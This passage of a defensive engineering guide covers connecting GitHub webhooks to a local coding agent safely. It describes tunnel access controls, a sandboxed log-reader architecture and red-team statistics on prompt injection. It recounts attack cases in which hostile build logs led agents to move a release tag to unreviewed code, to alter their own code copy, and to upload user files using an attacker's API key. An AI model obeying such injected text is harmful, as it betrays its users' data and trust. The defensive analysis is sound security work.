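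A private port is easy to make public by mistake. Serve and Funnel give it the same kind of address, ending in `.ts.net`, and Tailscale applies whichever command came last. An old start-up script that contains `funnel` would reopen the port to the internet. Tailscale's documentation is also inconsistent about whether Funnel is on by default. It is off until someone enables it according to the Funnel page, but on according to the Serve page. The reliable check is whether the tailnet's policy file grants the `funnel` attribute, and to whom. Enabling Funnel from the command line grants the attribute to every member of the tailnet by default.

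OpenClaw's *Tailscale* shows how an agent can treat Serve and Funnel differently. In Serve mode, the user can let people open the control page with their Tailscale identity instead of a password. To verify the identity in the request header, OpenClaw looks up the owner of the visitor's address through the Tailscale software on the same machine and checks that the two match. It also receives this traffic on a separate local port so that an ordinary local connection can't be treated as one from Tailscale, the kind of confusion that caused the BlueBubbles flaw. In Funnel mode, which makes the control page public, OpenClaw won't start without a password.

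### Checks at the tunnel's public end

A developer who keeps the tunnel can have the tunnel service reject unauthorized requests before they reach the laptop. The right check depends on whether the request comes from a person or a webhook provider.

#### Logins for people

Cloudflare Access puts a login in front of a tunnel on the developer's own domain. Visitors sign in with, for example, a Google account or an emailed code, and the browser then stores proof of the login. ngrok can require a Google or GitHub login, or a username and password. Open WebUI's *Cloudflare Tunnel and ngrok*, the instructions for a tool that gives remote access to a computer's shell, warns users not to run either tunnel without such a login.

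The same login blocks GitHub's webhooks. GitHub sends each event in one POST request and waits for a short reply. It can't choose an account, read an email or type in a code, so it gets the login page and the event never reaches the laptop.

Access has a separate policy type, Service Auth, for automated callers. Cloudflare's *Service tokens* explains that the caller sends an ID and a secret in two headers, or in one header if it supports only one. GitHub can't add these headers, so this works only with providers that can. Twilio can send a username and password, which works with ngrok's simplest login.

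#### An exception for one path

The usual solution with Access is to require a login on every path except the webhook's. Cloudflare's *Policies* calls this exception Bypass. A user in *Cloudflare Access?*, a thread on Cloudflare's forum, reports that it worked for a path named `/hooks`.

Bypass turns Access off for the requests it matches. If it applies to everyone, the receiver's signature check is the only protection left on that path. The developer can instead limit it to GitHub's webhook IP addresses. GitHub's *Delivering webhooks to private systems* recommends an address list for this purpose, together with a signature check, although GitHub is generally cautious about such lists. It also recommends accepting only HTTPS POST requests. Access policies can't select requests by method or check a GitHub signature, so the receiver has to do both.

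Cloudflare Access evaluates Bypass policies before Block policies, whatever their order on the screen, so a Block policy can't narrow a Bypass policy that is too broad. A policy that requires only a login with an emailed code admits anyone with an email address.

#### Signature checks at ngrok

ngrok can apply all of GitHub's recommendations itself. The policy below rejects everything except POST requests to one path, then checks the signature:

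```yaml
on_http_request:
  - expressions:
      - "req.method != 'POST' || req.url.path != '/webhook'"
    actions:
      - type: deny
        config:
          status_code: 404
  - actions:
      - type: verify-webhook
        config:
          provider: github
          secret: "<webhook secret>"
      - type: forward-internal
        config:
          url: https://receiver.internal
```

The last step sends the request to an internal endpoint, an address ending in `.internal` that ngrok makes reachable only through such a rule. This means a stranger who learns the public name can't bypass the checks. ngrok suggests testing the setup with an unsigned request, which should get a 403 error.

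According to ngrok's *Verify Webhook Action*, the setting `enforce: false` lets requests through even if the signature is wrong. It is meant for debugging, and a developer who forgets to remove it has no signature check at ngrok. The check also varies by provider. In ngrok's GitLab example, the caller only has to send the right token in a header, so the check doesn't show whether anyone changed the body.

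ngrok needs the webhook secret for this, so it could forge events as well as read them.

### Comparing the methods

A laptop that sleeps at night will miss events sent through a tunnel, with or without filtering. GitHub doesn't automatically resend failed deliveries, but it explains how to write a script that requests them again. The table assumes that the receiver or the relay checks GitHub's signature, except in the first row.

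| Method | What a stranger can reach | Who can read or forge events, besides GitHub | Delay | If the laptop is asleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tunnel, no checks | Every path on the port | Tunnel service can read and forge; anyone with the address can forge | Under a second | Delivery fails |
| Filtered tunnel (ngrok) | ngrok's public end | ngrok can do both, unless the receiver checks with a secret ngrok lacks | Under a second | Delivery fails |
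| Forwarding relay (Hookdeck) | Relay's address | Relay can read, and can forge if it does the checking | Under a second | Relay keeps a copy to retry by hand |
| Polled relay (Svix) | Relay's address | Relay can do both | About two seconds | Relay holds events until the next poll |
| Polling GitHub | Nothing | Nobody | Up to the polling interval | Program catches up when it next runs |

None of these methods automatically removes malicious instructions from an authentic event. If a stranger writes instructions for the agent in a GitHub issue, the event still passes the signature check at ngrok, Hookdeck or Svix, and a program that polls GitHub receives the same text. A relay can also keep a copy after a maintainer deletes the issue, and a later replay would send the text to the agent again. Svix's transformations or the receiver's own code can drop the issue's title and body, but only if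 the developer writes a rule for it.

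## A failed-build event taken through every layer of protection

The configuration below assumes that an outsider's instructions will reach the model through the build log, and that the model will sometimes follow them. Most of the protection therefore comes from limiting what the model can read, change and contact while the log is in its context.

### Three fields and a separate session

The receiver checks GitHub's signature, confirms that the event belongs to the developer's own repository, and ignores builds that succeeded. It then writes a new message and discards the original:

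```json
{ "repository_id": 481516234, "run_id": 17203948561, "status": "failure" }
```

As in the earlier build-failure filter, no field contains text an outsider could write. This version also leaves out the fork field, because the next step treats every log as hostile.

The message doesn't go to the Claude Code session where the developer is working. It goes to a launcher, an ordinary script with no language model, which handles each failed build like this:

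1. The launcher copies the code from the failed build into a new folder and removes files that agents load as instructions, such as `CLAUDE.md`.
2. It starts a fresh agent session, the reader, in an isolated container.
3. The reader fetches the log through a broker, a small program outside the container that holds the credentials.
4. The reader writes a short report and, if it finds a fix, a patch (a proposed change to the code).
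5. The launcher saves both files and deletes the container.
6. The developer reads the patch and decides whether to apply it. Until then, the main session sees nothing.

| Part | Can read | Can change | Can connect to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Webhooks and the signing secret | The list of waiting jobs | Nothing outside the laptop |
| Launcher and broker | Logs and code of one repository | Job folders and containers | GitHub and the model provider |
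| Reader | One log and one copy of the code | One report and one patch | The broker |
| Main session | The developer's files, and patches after approval | The project, with approval for risky steps | Whatever the developer allows |

This arrangement loses part of the appeal of channels, because the reader has no information about what the developer and the main agent were debugging. It may therefore spend time on something they already understand. The developer could give it a short note about the current work, but an attacker could then use a hostile log to try to steal the note.

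### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The untrusted content contains the attacker's instruction, and the agent follows it by sending the private data out. The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three, so Willison advises removing one.

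A main session that receives build failures directly has all three: it can read the developer's files and credentials, it opens the log, and it can send a web request to any address from its shell. In the layered configuration, the main session can still read the files and make outbound connections, but it never opens the log. The reader does that, without credentials or unrestricted outbound access.

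The reader has access to almost nothing worth stealing if the project is public. If the project is private, its code is private data, so the reader has two of the three capabilities, and only the restriction on outgoing connections prevents it from leaking the code. A log can also contain a password that the build printed by accident.

The trifecta describes what makes theft possible, but an agent can do other damage with fewer capabilities. In the GitInject test that delivered instructions through a failing build, Claude moved a release tag to unreviewed code without stealing anything. Limits on what the agent can change have to cover that case.

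### Where hostile text gets back in

The outsider's text returns as soon as the reader opens the log. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen next. The IBM team tested an assistant that diagnoses bugs reported on GitHub. When a reported error didn't match the code, the assistant often believed the report. Attackers could even get it to change its own copy of the code to match the false error, and that change then influenced the fix it proposed.

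A read-only copy of the code prevents the alteration, but the reader may still believe a false log, so the developer should treat the reader's report as a lead to check.

Hostile text may also enter the main session as part of the developer's own request if the developer pastes in the reader's report. The developer should describe the problem in their own words instead. The main session will also read the patched files, so the review has to cover comments and text strings as well as working code.

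### What each limit stops

#### Read-only tools

The reader can view the log, search the code and open a file, but it has no shell. The assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested had a shell restricted to a list of approved commands. Some of those commands could start others, and the testers used them to run programs on the company's servers. A function that can only return lines from a file is much harder to exploit this way.

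The launcher has already chosen the run, so the log tool should not accept a URL or run ID from the model. A hostile log then can't make the model fetch anything else.

#### A container or virtual machine

If the reader does manage to run something, the container limits what that program can reach. With Docker, a common program for running containers, the set-up could look like this:

```sh
docker network create --internal reader-net

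docker run --rm --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --cap-drop ALL --memory 2g --pids-limit 200 \
  --network reader-net \
  -v "$JOB/code:/code:ro" -v "$JOB/out:/out" \
  log-reader
```

The container has access to two folders from the laptop and can write to only one of them. The developer should never mount the home folder or Docker's control socket in the container, since a program that can use that socket can start a new container with access to any file on the machine.

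The `--rm` flag deletes the container when it stops. In one of the two products Eykholt and colleagues tested, files survived from one session to the next. In the other, the container could reach stored copies of other repositories.

A container shares the kernel of the system it runs on, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it is safer if the developer wants to run the failing test, which may be an outsider's program. On a Mac, Docker already runs its containers inside a virtual machine.

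#### No personal credentials

The broker holds two credentials, a GitHub token that can only read this repository and a key for the model provider. It adds them to requests after they leave the container, so the reader never receives them. If the same log reached the main session, instructions in it could target the developer's SSH keys, cloud tokens and saved passwords.

#### Restricted outgoing connections

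The reader needs to call a model, so it can't be completely offline. An agent can leak data even if it can contact only a short list of permitted sites. Willison describes an attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which by default could contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's API. Researchers put their own API key in the hostile text and got the agent to upload the user's files to the researchers' account.

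The broker prevents this by discarding any key the reader sends, adding the developer's key, and passing on only requests for a model's reply. A list of permitted domains would let the upload through because it restricts which domains receive data, but not which accounts on those domains. Google's coding tool Antigravity had a similar gap because its default list included a site where anyone can create an address and read whatever arrives there.

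DNS lookups need blocking too, since the attackers in Wiz's report used them to learn which agents had followed their instructions. Older versions of Docker let lookups out of networks marked as internal, so the developer should check that a lookup from inside the container fails. A connection from the container to any other port on the laptop should also fail.

#### Rate and cost limits

An outsider who can trigger builds can make them fail repeatedly, and each failure starts a model. The launcher could run one reader at a time, stop it after ten minutes, and start no more than 20 a day. The most expensive pull request in GitInject's tests cost $1.11, and at that price 20 readers would cost about $22. The outsider could use up the day's allowance, and the developer would then have to read the remaining logs.

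The model key should have its own spending limit in case the launcher's limit fails. Willison recommends that any credentials visible to a coding agent belong to non-production accounts with strict limits, so a thief gains little from them.

#### Approval for changes

Nobody approves individual steps inside the container. A step fails if the reader lacks permission for it. The developer must approve the finished patch and then, in the main session, any consequential action such as publishing a release.

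The review page should show plain text, with no images or clickable links, and make invisible characters visible. Willison reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and that images in those messages could leak data as soon as the user opened the messages. The launcher can also hold back any patch that changes build workflows, the list of software packages or an agent's settings, and prompt the developer to review it separately. The developer can still miss a subtle flaw in a patch, as with any contribution from a stranger.

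OpenClaw users advise each other to set similar limits. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) sorts 543 pieces of security advice from Reddit into seven strategies, including least-privilege access, isolation, network restriction and human approval. The study doesn't measure how well the advice works.

OpenClaw has settings for several of these limits. Its *Gateway exposure runbook*, a checklist for people who open their installation to outside messages, recommends a starting configuration that refuses all shell commands and sandboxes every session except the main one. A build failure should go to `/hooks/agent`, because text sent to `/hooks/wake` would reach the main session, which is not sandboxed.

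### How often current models obey hostile text

How often the reader obeys a hostile log depends heavily on how much work the attacker put into it. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows this with two kinds of test by the security company Gray Swan.

In the first kind, Gray Swan replays 1,804 fixed attacks from public contests, chosen because they worked on several models. The results exclude models that the contestants had targeted. The second kind uses Shade, an automated attacker trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Shade then gets 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer model. Gray Swan has since built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer on more varied attacks.

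Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Agents used a browser tool in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and Anthropic didn't see the scenarios beforehand.

| Test | Model and protection | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success |
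|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, fixed attacks | Fable 5.1, no injection safeguards | 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Shade, older version | Fable 5.1 with probes | 200 | 2.05% | 45% |
| Shade, stronger version | Fable 5.1 with probes | 200 | 12.80% | 90% |
| Shade, stronger version | Opus 5 with probes | 200 | 18.21% | 100% |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Trajectory Labs | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 10 | 5.83% | – |

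Probes scan a tool's output, such as a log, for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Without them, the stronger Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. A developer who builds the reader on other software may not have probes.

The Fable results include answers from two models, because an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable when a safety classifier decides that a request concerns hacking. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger Shade and no probes. Every successful attack came from one of those answers rather than from the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself.

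That zero may make Fable look safer than it is, since the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. An attacker might also be able to trigger the switch on purpose by mentioning hacking in the log. The 12.80% figure is more useful for planning because it includes the switch.

OpenAI's rates come from different tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks that hide instructions in content agents process had average success rates of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna had the lowest rate, but in the replay of attacks from GitHub it was the only one of five models to obey any, while Terra obeyed none. A model's rank in one test is so a poor guide to how it will handle a particular kind of attack.

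Newer models may do better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November.

### What a small rate means over many events

The earlier calculation for 200 attempts at a 0.5% success rate also applies to hostile logs. If each hostile log has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is `1 − (1 − p)^n`. Only hostile logs count towards *n*, and they may be a tiny share of all failed builds. At 0.1%, the rate for fixed attacks on Fable 5.1, 100 hostile logs give a 9.5% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 give 63%. At 2.05%, 100 logs give 87%, and at 12.80%, ten logs give 75%.

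The Shade results show how wrong the independence assumption can be. At a success rate of 2.05% per attempt, 200 independent attempts at each of the 40 scenarios should have broken about 39 of them. The older Shade's successes were concentrated in 18 scenarios, and all 200 attempts failed on each of the other 22.

An attacker may fail for months against a resistant set-up but succeed within the first few attempts against a weak one, and an average rate doesn't show which kind a developer has. Limiting the reader to 20 builds a day doesn't make the set-up more resistant, but it slows the attacker down and gives the developer more time to notice.

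None of the 720 attempts against each Claude model in auto mode succeeded, but even if they had been independent, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4%. They were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. In Anthropic's own browser test, one attack against Fable 5 did get past auto mode, after a switch to Opus 4.8.

### Better models or better attackers

The case for relying on the model is stronger than it was a year ago. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. On Gray Swan's fixed attacks, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. After Gray Swan added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, the success rate was 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1.

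If this continues, a developer might reasonably ask whether the launcher, broker and container are worth the trouble. They take time to build and can break, and a developer in a hurry may turn them off. Willison quotes a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team as saying that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. A colleague joked that the auto mode announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

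In the same system card, however, the older Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 without probes, while the stronger Shade succeeded in 90.93%. Both versions attacked the same model in the same 40 scenarios, so only the attacker had improved. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who keeps working on new ones.

Anthropic considers the stronger Shade a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. Shade trains on the same scenarios it will face and gets 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks discovery with every attempt. That is fair for a private receiver, whose instructions and replies the attacker can't see, but an attacker can install the same agent software and practise attacking it. Eykholt and colleagues made a similar point about the assistant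 they tested, which anyone could try on their own repository.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but wants more independent confirmation that it stops injection. His example closely resembles a failed build. A malicious package comes with instructions to download some model files before running the tests, and the download program steals the user's data. Willison can't see how any version of auto mode could recognise this, because installing something before a test is normal. The reader in the layered configuration can't install anything, but it might recommend the package in its report. The developer would then have to notice that something was wrong.

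A more robust model is still worth having, because it leaves fewer bad patches to catch when logs are hostile. The most expensive model isn't always the most robust. Sonnet 5 costs less than Opus 5 but resisted the stronger Shade slightly better with probes and much better without them.

### When people stop reading the prompts

A developer could leave out the reader and let the main session ask permission before each risky step. This only works if the developer reads the prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

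A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own machines or projects, so they had less to lose than the developer does. That could explain the low overall refusal rate more easily than the decline over a session.

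Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%), so human approval would have added almost nothing.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejected plans probably reflect taste or misunderstanding rather than danger, but the rate suggests that people read plans. This is a reason to ask the developer to approve one finished patch per build instead of 30 commands. If the developer reviewed patches as carelessly as the testers reviewed commands, the approval step would stop only about one bad patch in seven.

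#### Unattended sessions

A permission prompt pauses the session until someone answers it, so a build that fails at midnight may not be dealt with until morning.

Many people avoid the pause by turning the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses them. Other people gradually add rules that permanently approve certain commands. By June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had such a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which amounts to approving any program. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches modes.

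Skipping the prompts is the most dangerous choice for a main session that receives webhooks, because a hostile log could then lead directly to a shell command on the developer's laptop with nobody watching. Auto mode is better, but it returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session, so an unattended task may still stop.

The reader can run without permission prompts because its safety doesn't depend on them. It has only a few tools, and the container and broker enforce its limits even if a log completely misleads the model.

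### Detection and recovery

The reader has no legitimate reason to contact anything except the broker, so even one blocked connection is worth investigating. So is a request that contains an unfamiliar API key or a patch that changes an agent's settings. The launcher and broker should keep their records outside the container, because the container disappears after each build. A fake cloud key in the code folder can also help detect an attack if it comes from a service that sends an alert when someone tries to use it.

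OpenClaw's runbook includes a plan for an installation that unauthorized people may have been able to access. The first steps are to restrict the gateway to the loopback address, disable private messages on the main chat channels and refuse shell commands. The later steps also suit the developer's set-up.

**Closing the tunnel.** The developer stops the tunnel client and disables the webhook at GitHub. If the receiver is listed in Claude Code's configuration, they also need to remove it there, or it will start again with the next session. They should copy the records somewhere safe before anyone cleans up.

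The runbook puts **rotating secrets** before reviewing the logs, which makes sense because a thief can use a stolen key while the developer is still reading the logs. If only the reader was misled, the developer should replace the webhook secret, the repository token and the model key. The reader had none of them, but replacing them takes little work. If the main session obeyed hostile text, the developer should replace every credential it could read. If it ran an unknown program, the developer should create the new credentials on another computer, since the program may still be running on the laptop.

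The runbook's review covers audit logs, past runs, tool calls and configuration changes. For the main session, the developer should check most carefully anything that lasts beyond the session, such as start-up scripts, Git hooks, `CLAUDE.md` and the list of MCP servers. A hostile line in one of those files could take effect again after the tunnel reopens. Any patches approved since the first suspicious build also need a second review.

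To reopen the tunnel, the runbook advises loosening one control at a time and checking each change before making the next. The developer can send the receiver a signed test event, which should start a reader, and an unsigned one, which the receiver should reject. Attempts from inside the container to reach an outside website, look up a domain name, or write to the code folder should all fail. If the cause is still unclear, the developer can leave the tunnel closed and have the launcher poll GitHub for failed builds.
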